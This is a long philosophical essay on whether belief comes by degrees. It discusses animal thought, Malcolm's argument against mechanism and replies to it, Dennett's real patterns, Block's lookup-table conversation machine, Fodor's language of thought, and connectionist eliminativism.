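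Hutto and Satne agree with Davidson that the dog's behaviour gives us no grounds for choosing one content over another, but they conclude that its states are directed at the cat and the tree without having any content. On their view, when we say that the dog thinks the cat is up there, we pick out the features of the scene that it is responding to. Content arrives later, when people take part in shared practices with standards of correctness, above all speaking a language, though Hutto and Satne don't say that only a language could do this. As Slors explains the view, a frog that succeeds in feeding itself has not thereby got anything right, because it has no other concepts to contrast with "food".

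This removes the puzzle about which tree the dog has in mind, but it makes the dog's mistake harder to describe. A dog that barks up the right tree also fails to catch the cat, but only Malcolm's dog is wrong about where the cat is. If its state has no content, it can't be wrong in this sense, and Hutto and Satne must explain the difference between the two dogs some other way. They could say that Malcolm's dog is directed at a place where the cat no longer is, but that is close to saying that the dog represents the cat as being there.

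Others argue that our difficulty in putting an animal's thoughts into words doesn't show that it has none. Hutto and Satne quote the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who grants that we have to use adult concepts to describe the thoughts of animals and infants but says "this is our problem, not theirs". He expects scientists who study the mind to work out what the contents of those thoughts are.

Bar-On (2019), in *Crude Meaning, Brute Thought*, looks for the intermediate stage in the way animals and young children express themselves. She objects that Hutto and Satne leave as wide a gap as Davidson did, since contentless states don't foreshadow thoughts with content. Her examples include alarm calls, threat gestures, begging for food, and the bow a dog makes to invite another to play. These do more than a symptom such as red spots on the skin, because they show others what state the animal is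 in, and often what it is responding to, in a way that moves them to act. They require much less than speech, because the animal needn't intend anyone to recognise its intentions.

She describes a small girl who sees a new teddy bear. The girl may gasp and reach for it, say "Uh!", or call out "Teddy!" as she reaches, and later she may say "I want Teddy!" without reaching at all. These responses don't show that wanting comes by degrees, though they look like steps toward language with no obvious point at which meaning begins. The girl may want the bear just as fully when she gasps as when she speaks, and may only be expressing it differently. The example is better evidence against Davidson's claim that desire needs language than for gradualism.

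Bar-On calls the thoughts of creatures at this stage brute thoughts, and proposes that their content can't go beyond what the creature is able to communicate. She doesn't defend this principle independently, and the dog gives us a reason to doubt it. Its barking may communicate little more than excitement about something up there, but its pursuit is more specific, because it chased a particular cat and ran to a particular tree. Bar-On could reply that the pursuit shows skilled perception, like whatever guides us when we ride a bicycle, and not a thought that goes through the dog's mind. Yet Malcolm's observer at the window judges what the dog thinks from where it ran as well as from its barking, and the judgment would be almost as convincing if the dog had stared silently up into the oak.

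## The man on the ladder and the complete physical explanation of his behaviour

The wind blows a man's hat onto a roof, and he climbs a ladder to fetch it. The natural explanation is that he wants his hat and believes he needs the ladder to reach it. He could say so himself, so even people who think belief requires language would not object. Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, asks what would happen to this explanation if neuroscience were complete.

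Malcolm imagines a theory that treats the human body as being as complete a causal system as a petrol engine. Under its laws, an organism with a certain structure makes a certain movement whenever it is in a certain neural state. The theory explains every movement except those caused by an outside push or pull, without mentioning beliefs, desires or purposes. "Mechanism" is Malcolm's name for the view that some such theory is true. He argues that if mechanism is true, nobody has ever wanted or believed anything. There would then be no point in asking whether belief comes by degrees.

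### Malcolm's argument

The core of the argument has four steps:

1. The man's neural states, given the laws, are sufficient for every movement he makes on the ladder.
2. He would therefore have made those movements whether or not he wanted his hat.
3. A desire causes a movement only if the movement would not have happened without the desire.
4. His desire therefore did not cause his movements and does not explain them.

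Malcolm compares this with a man who turns a doorknob just as a hidden electric motor opens the door. Once we know about the motor, we stop saying the man opened the door. If a second motor turned the knob, he can claim only that he moved his hand. The neural theory then explains how his hand moved, and Malcolm thinks we should give up that claim too.

Malcolm admits that the last case is different. Turning a knob normally opens a door, although it failed to here, but a man doesn't normally do something else in order to move his hand. A second difference is more damaging to the comparison. The motor would have opened the door even if the man had kept his hands in his pockets, but we don't yet know whether the neural states of the man on the ladder would have occurred if he had not wanted his hat.

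### Principles that are true by meaning

Malcolm thinks a complete neural theory would refute our ordinary explanations of behaviour. But it wouldn't disprove the principles they rest on, as chemistry disproved those of phlogiston theory, because he thinks these principles can't be false. One of them is that a man who wants his hat, and believes he must climb a ladder to get it, will climb unless something counts against it. He might be afraid of heights, for example, or suspect that someone will take the ladder away while he is on the roof. This principle follows from what "want" means, so if he stayed on the ground when there was no obstacle, real or imagined, he would not really want his hat.

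Neural laws, by contrast, could conceivably fail. Suppose that a certain brain state always raises a person's right hand unless the arm is broken or tied down. Even when we have excluded every such obstacle, we can conceive of the hand staying where it is. Malcolm concludes that neural laws can't be more basic than the principles of ordinary explanation, because those principles can't fail and so don't depend on laws that could.

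A principle that is true by meaning can still fail to apply to anything. A witch is by definition someone with magical powers, and this remains true although there are no witches. Malcolm thinks that if mechanism were true, the principles of ordinary explanation would also apply to nothing. He rejects the alternative that people do have desires but something always interferes with them, because there isn't always an obstacle. A man who wants to be across a river, and thinks he has to swim, will swim unless he can't, or is afraid of drowning, or hates getting wet. The neural causes can't be the obstacle either, because a desire that could never affect behaviour would not be a desire. Malcolm concludes that if mechanism is true, nobody has desires, intentions or beliefs about how to fulfil them.

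In a note, Malcolm describes a young man who says he wants to be a trapeze artist and believes this requires daily exercise, but who often fails to exercise. He may not really want it, or he may want it but be lazy. Malcolm says that in some cases like this there might be no definite right answer. He therefore accepts borderline cases of wanting, but he thinks mechanism would remove our desires completely rather than turn them all into borderline cases.

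### Whether anyone could assert mechanism

To assert something is to utter a sentence intentionally, so if mechanism rules out intentions, nobody can assert anything, including that mechanism is true. Malcolm thinks the absurdity lies in asserting mechanism. He doesn't think mechanism contradicts itself, and he allows that the universe might have contained only organisms of which it was true. It is similarly absurd for a man to announce that he is unconscious, but someone else could truly say it of him, whereas nobody could assert mechanism. Nobody could have grounds for asserting it either, since the noises a person made would have causes but not reasons.

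Malcolm doesn't claim this refutes mechanism, and he thinks scientists might one day confirm a theory of the kind he describes. The paradox also depends on his earlier argument. If complete neural causes leave room for intentions, a believer can assert mechanism, and for good reasons. We know that people assert things, so the paradox gives us as much reason to doubt step 2 as to doubt mechanism.

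In *Mechanism and Rationality*, Williamson (1988) agrees with Malcolm that the two kinds of explanation conflict, and concludes that mechanism is false. He holds that an action can be rational only if physical causes do not fully determine it. His conclusion is a bold prediction about the brain, and it rests on an argument with a disputed step.

### Goldman's reply

The philosopher Alvin Goldman answered Malcolm almost at once. He accepts step 3, except when two causes are each sufficient alone. He denies step 2, arguing that a neural state can be sufficient for a movement even if the movement would not have happened without the desire, as long as the neural state would not have occurred without the desire either.

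An example that Malcolm uses for another purpose shows how this could be so. He supposes that people become hungry whenever their cells are starved in a certain way, so starved cells are sufficient for hunger. But if a woman's cells are starved because she skipped three meals, it is also true that she would not be hungry if she had eaten. To say that she would have been hungry anyway, we have to imagine that her cells starved even though she ate. Step 2 makes a similar assumption by removing the man's desire while leaving his brain exactly as it was.

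McCarthy has a general account of such claims about what would have happened, which he illustrates with two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell. One thinks the pupil would have stayed up if he had bent his knees, and the other blames his failure to put his weight on the downhill ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the first was right. They can do this because they share a theory of skiing that treats the bend of the knees and the placement of the weight as separate quantities, so they can imagine changing one without the other. McCarthy thinks the claim about the knees has a definite truth value within this theory, even though no single state of the whole world corresponds to the pupil's having bent his knees.

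Our ordinary theory of action treats the man's desire for his hat and his belief about the ladder as separate variables. If we remove the desire and keep the belief, he stays on the ground. The neural theory has no variable called "desire", so we can't infer from that theory alone what he would have done without one, let alone that he would have climbed anyway.

Goldman's reply still needs a reason why the neural state would not have occurred without the desire. Malcolm considers three possible reasons and rejects them all.

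| Proposal | Why the man would not have climbed without the intention | Malcolm's objection |
|---|---|---|
| The intention is the neural state | Without the intention, the cause of the movement would be missing | It makes no sense to look for an intention's place in the brain, and nobody can explain how two such different properties could be one |
| The neural state causes both the intention and the movement, and the intention causes nothing | Without the intention, their common cause would be missing | The state that makes people climb might then always have caused an intention not to climb, which is absurd |
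| Having the intention consists in climbing and in behaviour that expresses the intention | Without the intention, some of this behaviour would be missing, and so would its cause | A man can intend to climb and then stop because he fears looking ridiculous, and we can't list all such obstacles without mentioning other desires and beliefs |

In *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds*, Douglas Long argues that Malcolm asks for too much in requiring that everyone who wants their hat share one kind of brain state. It is enough if this man's wanting his hat corresponded, on this occasion, to some complex arrangement in his body, so that certain neural events would not have occurred if he had not wanted it. This is a modest claim, and anyone who thinks people are made entirely of physical parts has reason to accept it.

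Long also argues that desires and neural events can't compete, because a desire as such could not make a muscle contract. But if the man's desire never moves any part of him, it is harder to see how he climbs because of it. Williamson similarly objects that Goldman's view leaves our mental lives with no effect on our behaviour. When the air pressure falls, the needle of a barometer drops and a storm may follow. There may be a sense in which the storm would not have come if the needle had not dropped, but the needle doesn't cause storms. Goldman's reply therefore defeats Malcolm's argument without showing that desires are causes. To show that, we would need to know how the desire is related to the neural state.

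Jaegwon Kim reopened the dispute in *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (1993). In a passage reproduced in the blog post *quote of day* (2011), he describes a situation in which two events, each necessary and sufficient for the other, are both supposed to explain the same thing. He calls this situation "inherently unstable". If one investigator blamed a fire on a cigarette and another blamed a faulty wire, and both added that in this building the cigarette and the fault never occur apart, we would want to know why. We would be satisfied if the investigators turned out to be describing the same thing, or if one event had caused the other, but not if they told us only that both explanations were correct.

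### The displacement principle

In *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), Dennett takes Malcolm to hold that "the mechanistic displaces the purposive". Strander calls this the displacement principle. Under this principle, if a movement has a mechanistic explanation, every explanation of it by beliefs and desires is false.

Some cases seem to support the principle. Dennett imagines a man who never says the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects unconscious hatred, while someone else thinks the man has bet that he can go a year without saying it. Then a neurosurgeon finds that a tiny lesion in the speech centre of his brain is the cause, and we drop both explanations.

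Dennett thinks that such cases mislead us. We mostly look for physical explanations when something has broken down, so we come to associate them with a failure of reason. These explanations also tend to be short, as in the case of the wasp. But we can explain something without assuming either that it is rational or that it isn't. If someone asks whether a calculator will give 108 as the product of 18 and 6, we can do the multiplication and say yes. If he then tells us that his wife designed it and is no mathematician, we can no longer assume that it multiplies correctly, so we have to study her blueprints. We haven't assumed that it doesn't, though, and if the blueprints show that it was bound to print 108, the answer is still correct.

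The lesion keeps the man from saying "father" whatever he wants or believes, so he would fail even if someone offered him a fortune to say it. By contrast, if a neighbour shouts to the man on the ladder that the hat has blown down into the garden, the shout changes what happens in his brain and he climbs down again. A physical cause displaces an explanation by beliefs when it would have had the same effect whatever the person believed, and the neural causes of ordinary actions don't meet that condition.

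But the calculator example doesn't show that beliefs exist, because an answer can be correct even if nothing in the machine believes it. In the same essay, Dennett says that we can judge whether the intentional stance works on an object without settling whether the object really has beliefs. Rejecting the displacement principle allows us to keep describing people in terms of belief after neuroscience is complete, but it doesn't by itself show that these descriptions are true.

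In a postscript, Malcolm admits that he has not really proved that the two kinds of explanation exclude each other. But he notices that when he thinks of sounds as caused by events in the nervous system, they tend to stop seeming like speech, especially if he imagines a technician controlling them. He isn't sure whether a misleading picture is responsible. Long distinguishes the psychological question of whether believing in mechanism would lead us to see people as automata from the question of whether it would justify us in doing so, and Malcolm's reaction is evidence only about the psychological question.

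The technician may well be what misleads us. Malcolm describes a boy running after a ball and supposes that a technician could predict the boy's every movement from his nervous system, without considering where the ball is. He then supposes that a technician could also produce the same movements at will. These cases are very different, because when the boy runs by himself and the ball rolls to the left, light from it reaches his eyes and changes what his nervous system does next. An explanation can leave out the ball only if it starts after the ball has had its effect. If a technician controls the boy's limbs, the ball's position makes no difference unless the technician takes account of it.

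### A program with no secrets

Malcolm's theory of the brain is imaginary, but we already have complete explanations of some machines. McCarthy considers a computer program for which we have the full listing. We could in principle find out what it would do in any environment by simulating both, without using the idea of belief. He nevertheless gives several reasons for ascribing beliefs to it:

- We usually can't observe the program's present state directly, and what we do know about it may be easiest to express in terms of beliefs and goals.
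- A simulation might be a billion times too slow, or we might not know enough about the environment to run one.
- No finite number of simulations can establish some general facts about what the program does.
- Its beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the listing, and closer to what its designer had in mind, which helps in finding faults.
- The difference between two programs may be easiest to describe as a difference in what they believe.

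One of his examples is a time-sharing system, which divides one computer's time among many users. Suppose a user complains that it won't run his program. The system may believe that he doesn't want to run it, that he has just had a turn, or that he has used up his quota. An engineer can often test these possibilities with surprisingly little knowledge of how the system works inside.

McCarthy says all his reasons are epistemological, meaning they come from limits on what we can find out and work out. They are good reasons to think it is useful to talk about a program's beliefs. But an observer without those limits would not need to talk this way, and these reasons could not persuade that observer that the program has beliefs.

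### The robots in Conway's Life

McCarthy uses his most elaborate example to argue that even creatures who know all the physics of their world would need to ascribe beliefs. The example is set in Life, a system devised by the mathematician John Conway, which runs on a grid of square cells that are each on or off. At every step, all the cells follow the same rule. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off.

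Some patterns are easy to predict. Suppose three cells in a horizontal row are on and all the others are off. The middle cell has two neighbours that are on, so it stays on, but the end cells have only one each and turn off. The cells directly above and below the middle one each have three, so they turn on. The row has become a column, which becomes a row again at the next step, and so on for ever.

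Conway and Bill Gosper showed that much larger patterns can work as computers and copy themselves. McCarthy imagines many such patterns as robots that share the grid, study their world, and pursue goals together or against each other. The robots know the rule and how every cell started, so they could in principle work out everything that will happen.

In practice, the robots' predictions would always come too late, because the robots are themselves patterns of cells and take longer to simulate their world than the world takes to change. They also could not find a method that predicted every pattern in advance. If they had one, someone could build a robot that used it at ten o'clock to find out whether it would raise a flag at noon, and then did the opposite. The prediction would be wrong, so no method can always give the right answer in time. McCarthy compares this with the proof that no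 program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

He concludes that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the other robots, and predict that they will do what they believe will achieve their goals. Its designer could build this in, or the robot could learn it from experience or from experiments on how robots are made. It could not learn this from the rule of Life alone, because the same rule allows infinitely many kinds of robot.

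McCarthy admits that he has no idea how to prove that robots would need to ascribe beliefs. The argument about the flag rules out a method that always works, but a robot might still make good guesses about a particular neighbour without ascribing beliefs to it. It might notice, for example, that the neighbour always turns left at a wall. McCarthy's conclusion is more plausible when the neighbour pursues the same goal in many different ways, because simple habits would then be a poor guide to what it will do next.

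But even if he is right about the robots, someone outside the grid with a fast enough computer could run a copy of the whole grid ahead of time and see what each robot was going to do. This spectator would not need to ascribe beliefs to anything. If the only reason to say that the robots have beliefs is that other robots need the idea, the spectator has no reason to say so.

### What the Martians miss

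The Martians in Nozick's thought experiment are spectators of this kind. Dennett replies that they would still miss a real pattern, because countless different movements would have placed the stockbroker's order. He compares these movements to spark plugs. Many different devices would fit the socket and do the job, and someone who doesn't realise this doesn't understand how the engine works.

Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human being. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone and hear her say that her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating an enormous number of physical interactions, including those that slow the car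 at a junction five miles away and keep it from crashing. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian who knew nothing of beliefs and desires.

The contest shows how efficient the human's method is, but the Martian gets the right answer too. The Martian could also work out what would have happened if the broker had moved his fingers differently, and so list all the movements that would have placed the same order. But it would have no account of what those movements have in common. Dennett's point is therefore close to Bennett's unity condition.

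If so, the argument works much better for the broker than for a thermostat. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, considers the claim that a thermostat does what it can to keep a room close to 68 degrees. We can say instead that its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70. A single physical description replaces the description in terms of goals, so an engineer who never mentions a thermostat's beliefs seems to miss nothing, whereas the Martians miss something about us.

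Dennett adds that a Martian who competes against a human being is already treating that human as a believer. He also thinks that any being that makes and communicates predictions must regard itself as having beliefs. This shows that the Martians would have the concept of belief, but not that they would be right to apply it to us.

### Whether the pattern is enough

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) is about what makes a pattern real. Dennett prints six rectangles, each with 900 black and white dots, all made by a program that draws five black bars and then adds random noise, much more in some than in others. We could describe any of them dot by dot in 900 bits, or one yes-or-no answer for each dot. If there is little noise, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits. Dennett proposes that data contain a real pattern if any description of them is shorter than the dot-by-dot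 one, whether or not anyone ever thinks of it.

Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe the bars. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one of the 900 dots, because they allow 1,024 combinations. If nine dots are wrong, the whole description takes 190 bits, compared with 900 for recording every dot separately. With 80 wrong dots it also takes 900, so this way of listing exceptions no longer saves anything, though a cleverer one might. In the noisiest of Dennett's rectangles, the bars have disappeared.

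On this account, a pattern can be stronger, weaker or absent. That suits a gradualist about belief, since people forget things, make mistakes and contradict themselves, and we can never predict their behaviour perfectly from the beliefs we ascribe to them. The account also goes further than McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs. The shorter description exists even for a Martian who doesn't need it, so the pattern does not depend on anyone's limitations.

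Whether beliefs exist in the sense that matters to Malcolm is another question. Dennett compares them to centres of gravity. Some of his critics think centres of gravity are useful fictions, and others, including Dretske, think they are real. Dennett replies that centres of gravity are worth taking seriously because they help us describe real forces. He contrasts them with his "lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost. This point is just as well defined but has no use.

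The comparison with a centre of gravity partly answers the charge that beliefs would do nothing, which Williamson makes against both Dennett and Goldman. We can explain why a bookcase toppled by saying that its centre of gravity was no longer above its base. The centre of gravity doesn't push anything, and a physicist could give a complete explanation from the forces on every part of the bookcase. But the first explanation is still true, and the bookcase would have stayed up if its centre of gravity had been lower. In much the same way, a man might climb a ladder because he wants his hat. People who think of a desire as something inside the man that sets him moving will find this answer too weak.

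Fodor, one of them, holds that the pattern must come from structures in the brain, and that beliefs are among these structures. Dennett calls his own view a milder realism because it requires no such structures. The two views also differ about people who deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. A strong realist says that such a person has definite beliefs, even if we can't identify them from the intentional stance. Dennett says that sometimes there is no fact about exactly what the person believes.

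Malcolm's technician is a harder test for the milder view. Suppose the technician watches the ball and moves the boy's limbs exactly as the boy would have. The boy's body shows the same pattern as before, and we can predict where it will run by supposing that he wants the ball, even though he may not want it. Dennett could answer that we would predict still more if we ascribed the beliefs and desires to the technician, since we would then expect the running to stop when the technician went to lunch. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that we can't tell whether the boy has a belief from the pattern in his movements unless we also know what is producing them.

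## The machine that looks up its answers

When Malcolm's technician controls the boy's limbs, at least one person with beliefs is behind what the boy does. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that behaves just as sensibly with nobody controlling it and, in his view, no thought inside it. He uses it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue against the idea that intelligence is just a capacity for sensible behaviour. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, so his argument applies to belief as well.

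The machine holds typed conversations that last up to an hour. Its programmers list every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side is sensible. They might base the replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the person answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It goes on like this until the hour is up.

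Suppose a man types that his dog died this morning, and the machine replies that it is sorry and asks how old the dog was. We could predict its later remarks quite well by supposing that it believes the dog is dead. For example, it won't suggest taking the dog for a walk. That seems to make the machine a believer on Dennett's definition. But Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever thing it says. If he is right, a person and a machine could have the same capacity for conversation although only the person has beliefs, and the difference must lie in how they produce their replies.

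Learning how something works would therefore sometimes be a good reason to stop crediting it with beliefs. Block gives the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. He moves second in one game and first in the other, so he can copy each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. Once we know his method, his play is no longer evidence of his intelligence.

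Block doesn't conclude, as Malcolm did, that any complete mechanism would have this effect. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose brains process information very differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. Block's machine is different because its processing is so elementary. He holds that thought requires a certain richness of processing, which may have something to do with learning and solving problems, though he admits that he can't say much more about it.

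*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. One obvious difference from people is that the machine has nothing left to say when its stored conversations run out. Block answers that people can't talk for ever either, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years.

### The size of the table

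The machine's rule can be stated in a sentence or two, but its table would be too large to fit in the universe. Suppose we divide English into 50,000 word-pieces, which are short words and fragments of longer ones, and list every string of 100 pieces, or roughly 75 words. Each of the 100 places has 50,000 choices, so there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ strings. Since 5¹⁰⁰ is about 10⁷⁰, the total is about 10⁴⁷⁰.

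Most of these strings are nonsense. But even if only 50 pieces could sensibly come next at each place, there would be 50¹⁰⁰ strings, or about 10¹⁷⁰. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Doubling the length of the conversation squares the number of strings. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for a full hour.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculates how long such a machine could keep talking if its storage were as dense as physics could conceivably allow. He assumes a speed of 200 words a minute and five bits of information per word, so every extra second of talk makes the table about 100,000 times larger. A store the size of the universe would last about 37 seconds. If the universe were ten times older, and so ten times wider, the store would last less than a second longer. A store that large would be useless, because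 signals would take billions of years to cross it. When Shieber allows for the travel time, the limit falls to about 27 seconds.

### Whether an impossible machine matters

Block replies that his machine needs only to be logically possible. A single conceivable case of sensible talk without thought refutes the claim that thinking consists in being able to talk sensibly, even if the laws of physics rule that case out. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, dismisses such cases. He imagines a cow giving birth to something exactly like a shark, atom for atom, and says that a biologist who was asked whether it was a shark would take the question as a laboured joke.

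Dennett makes the same point about magnets, which attract iron and also have atoms aligned in a certain way. If physicists found something that attracted iron without having this structure, he thinks they would have much more important things to worry about than what to call it, because their whole picture of magnetism would be wrong. He says only an intelligent, thinking agent will ever pass the Turing Test in our world. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

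If Dennett means only that good conversation is strong evidence of thought, Shieber's calculation supports him, since we will never meet a lookup table that can keep up a long conversation. But it supports him only because anything of a reasonable size that talks sensibly for an hour must work out its replies instead of finding them all in a list. Physicists likewise explain the magnets' attraction by the alignment of their atoms. An account of belief that mentions only behaviour leaves out the internal process that makes behaviour such good evidence.

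Dennett had already partly accepted this. In 1978, replying to an early version of Block's paper, he proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially as the task gets longer. Block answers that this concedes his point, since it puts a condition on the processing as well as on the behaviour. He also doubts that the condition is strong enough. A computer that calculated the path of every particle in a philosopher's body could control a robot that argued just as the philosopher does, without any exponential search. Block thinks the computer would be calculating paths and not doing philosophy, although he admits that he hasn't fully argued for this.

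The same point holds for tables small enough to build. In noughts and crosses, each of the nine squares is empty or contains a nought or a cross, so there are at most 3⁹, or 19,683, positions. A cheap chip can store the best move for each position, and a device that plays those moves will never lose. A child who plays equally well may block a corner because she believes that her opponent is about to win there. If we had said that the device believed this too, finding the table inside it would be a good reason to withdraw the claim.

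Dennett could point out that the child would do fairly well on a larger board, while the device would fail. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives a similar example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so can't supply the answer to 13 × 12. (Language models can't simply be looking up whole conversations, because the table would have to be too large.) The difference in behaviour on the larger board is real, but we would need to try that board to discover it, whereas anyone who knew about the list could have predicted it.

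### Thinking done in advance

Dennett also questions whether looking up an answer is a sign of mindlessness. A ship's navigator takes a book of tables to sea because someone has already done the hard calculations, and using the book shows foresight. Dennett then imagines that Oscar Wilde lay awake at night composing witty replies to things people might say, and memorised them with an index so he could produce them instantly. We might be a little disappointed in him, but the jokes would still be his. Dennett concludes that a giant table of good answers would be the work of some intelligent agent, even if we couldn't tell whose.

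Block would agree that somebody had been clever. He compares his machine to a two-way radio, which also passes on the intelligence of others. But a person at the other end of a radio hears the question, whereas Block's programmers never do. When the machine says it is sorry about the dog, none of them believes that this man's dog has died, because none of them has heard of him. They only worked out what to say if somebody reported such a thing. Wilde, by contrast, hears the remark, understands it and sees that one of his replies fits. A lot of thought went into the machine's answer, but nobody has the belief that we were tempted to ascribe to the machine.

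In a note, Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had arisen by cosmic accident, without programmers. Dennett accepts that this is logically possible but refuses to take such cases seriously. His point about earlier thinking can therefore defeat Block's argument only if he is also right to ignore machines that are only logically possible.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, suggests another way the table might come about. If scientists could write a program that modelled a human mind, an automatic procedure could, in principle, rewrite it as a table, much as software tools rewrite programs to make them run faster. McDermott argues that anyone who would credit the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too. Rewriting a program preserves its answers, but Block asks whether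 anything besides the answers matters. A procedure that replaces all the working out with a list may have removed what matters, just as a program that prints a multiplication table produces a sheet that can't multiply.

### Sentences in the head

Block's argument shows at most that one kind of processing is not enough for belief. Fodor makes a much more definite proposal about what is needed. On his view, people think in an inner language of thought, and each belief is a separate structure stored in the brain, with parts that correspond roughly to words. He takes reasoning to be a physical process that works on these structures according to their form. When someone who believes that the train will be late if it snows comes to believe that it is snowing, the two structures together produce a third, which is the belief that the train will be late.

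This would explain how a brain of limited size can do without anything like Block's table. With 100 names and 20 verbs, we can form 200,000 sentences like "Ann likes Bob" (100 × 20 × 100), but we need to store only the 120 words and a rule for combining them. The same parts also make up "Bob likes Ann", so we should expect anyone who can think one to be able to think the other. Dennett takes this to be the main argument for a language of thought. The brain learns new skills, words and theories almost without limit, and in 1981 human language was the only model anyone had of a system that could represent so much with so few parts.

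Dennett thought some loose version of the language of thought theory would probably turn out to be true, but he denied that it had to be, because the pattern in human behaviour that Nozick's Martians would miss could exist without a matching pattern of structures in the brain. He also noted that every detailed model of a language of thought so far had run into a combinatorial explosion of its own.

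In *Get Real*, Dennett imagines that we had found "belief-boxes" in people's heads that caused their behaviour, and almost identical boxes in the trunks of redwood trees that did nothing. We might then have classified believers by their boxes. As it is, we start from the behaviour and look for whatever inside accounts for it. Dennett accepts that a head full of sawdust could not sustain beliefs. A believer must have parts that can change state as it learns, but these needn't correspond to beliefs one by one. He mentions CYC, an artificial intelligence project that stored millions of hand-written statements and used a program to draw inferences from them. Its store is closer to sentences in the head than anything we know of in people, but few people would call a theory of which sentences appear in such a store a theory of belief.

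Fodor's view also has to account for beliefs that nobody has ever considered. Most people believe that no elephant has played the violin in a submarine, but they have presumably never stored a sentence about it. A defender can reasonably reply that people only need to be able to infer it from what they have stored, but then some of the things we ordinarily call beliefs are not separate structures.

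### Networks without separate beliefs

If belief requires separate structures and the brain has none, then nobody believes anything. Eliminativism about beliefs is the claim that beliefs don't exist, just as witches and phlogiston don't. Its best-known defenders are Paul and Patricia Churchland, who regard our everyday talk of beliefs and desires as a poor theory of human behaviour. Paul Churchland complained that it explains little about sleep, learning or mental illness and has hardly improved since ancient Greece. The Churchlands expect neuroscience to replace it with a better theory. Unlike Malcolm's conclusion, theirs depends on what the successful theory contains.

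Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, describe the kind of theory that might lead to this result. They begin with three assumptions they find in ordinary talk about belief, which they call propositional modularity: beliefs have content, cause behaviour and other beliefs, and are separate from one another. We can say, for example, that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys were in the refrigerator.

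We also assume that someone can hold two relevant beliefs and draw a conclusion from only one of them. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and we assume there is a fact about which.

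Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small artificial network to judge sixteen statements, ten true and six false, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have fleas". They encoded each statement as the values of 16 input units. These units were connected to four middle units, which were connected to a single output unit. Training adjusted the strengths of the connections until the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not among the sixteen, so it was doing more than looking up answers in a table.

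This network has 73 numbers, including the adjustable settings of its units, and no single one stores "Dogs have fur". Many of the numbers contribute to every answer, and each helps with many statements. When Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs", the differences between the two networks were spread throughout. We can't point to the part that holds the added statement, or say whether the information about dogs' fur was active while the network was judging a statement about cats. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if human memory works like this, it contains nothing we could identify with beliefs.

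Ramsey and colleagues do not try to show that human memory works like this. People can also learn a new fact by hearing it once, as Henry did when someone told him where the keys were, but a network of this kind needs retraining to learn one. Another possible objection is that the network stores each statement separately in some way nobody has noticed. Ramsey and colleagues admit that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but they think critics should have to show that it is likely.

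On a third suggestion, the belief that dogs have fur is the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern of activity in its middle units when it receives that statement. Unlike the activity, the disposition lasts while the network is doing other things, as a belief must. But Ramsey and colleagues reply that we still can't say one disposition contributed to a particular inference while another didn't. We also can't settle Clouseau's case by asking what he would have concluded without one of his two beliefs, because either one would have been enough.

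*Folk psychology and cognitive architecture* calls this the most widely debated argument from networks to eliminativism, and points out that it depends on the claim that our everyday idea of belief includes propositional modularity. Even if it does, people can be wrong about the properties of something that exists. Ramsey and colleagues point out that Copernicus showed that older astronomers were wrong about how planets moved, not that there were no planets. They think beliefs would be more like phlogiston, but admit that this is a judgement call and that there is no exact test. If we gave up the assumption that there is always a fact about which belief Clouseau used, we could still say that he thinks the butler is lying and predict that he will question him again. That looks more like correcting a theory about beliefs than discovering that there are none.

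### Which requirements come by degrees

Fodor's requirement gives the sharpest threshold, since a structure is either stored or not. A creature whose inner states have no reusable parts would have no beliefs, however many states it had. But the ability to recombine parts can be more or less general. Ten names and ten descriptions make 100 simple thoughts of the form "Ann is tall", and a creature might be able to think only 30 of them. The philosopher Gareth Evans required thinkers to be able to make all such combinations, but Dennett treats this as an ideal that every believer approaches and none meets. He sees a series of cases, from states usable for only one task to states usable in more and more kinds of reasoning.

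We could measure how separately a system stores its information, though Ramsey and colleagues treat separateness as something a system either has or lacks. We could remove one answer from a network and count how many of its other answers changed. A network in which one other answer changed would store its information more separately than one in which all of them did. Anyone who makes separateness a condition of belief must therefore say how much is enough.

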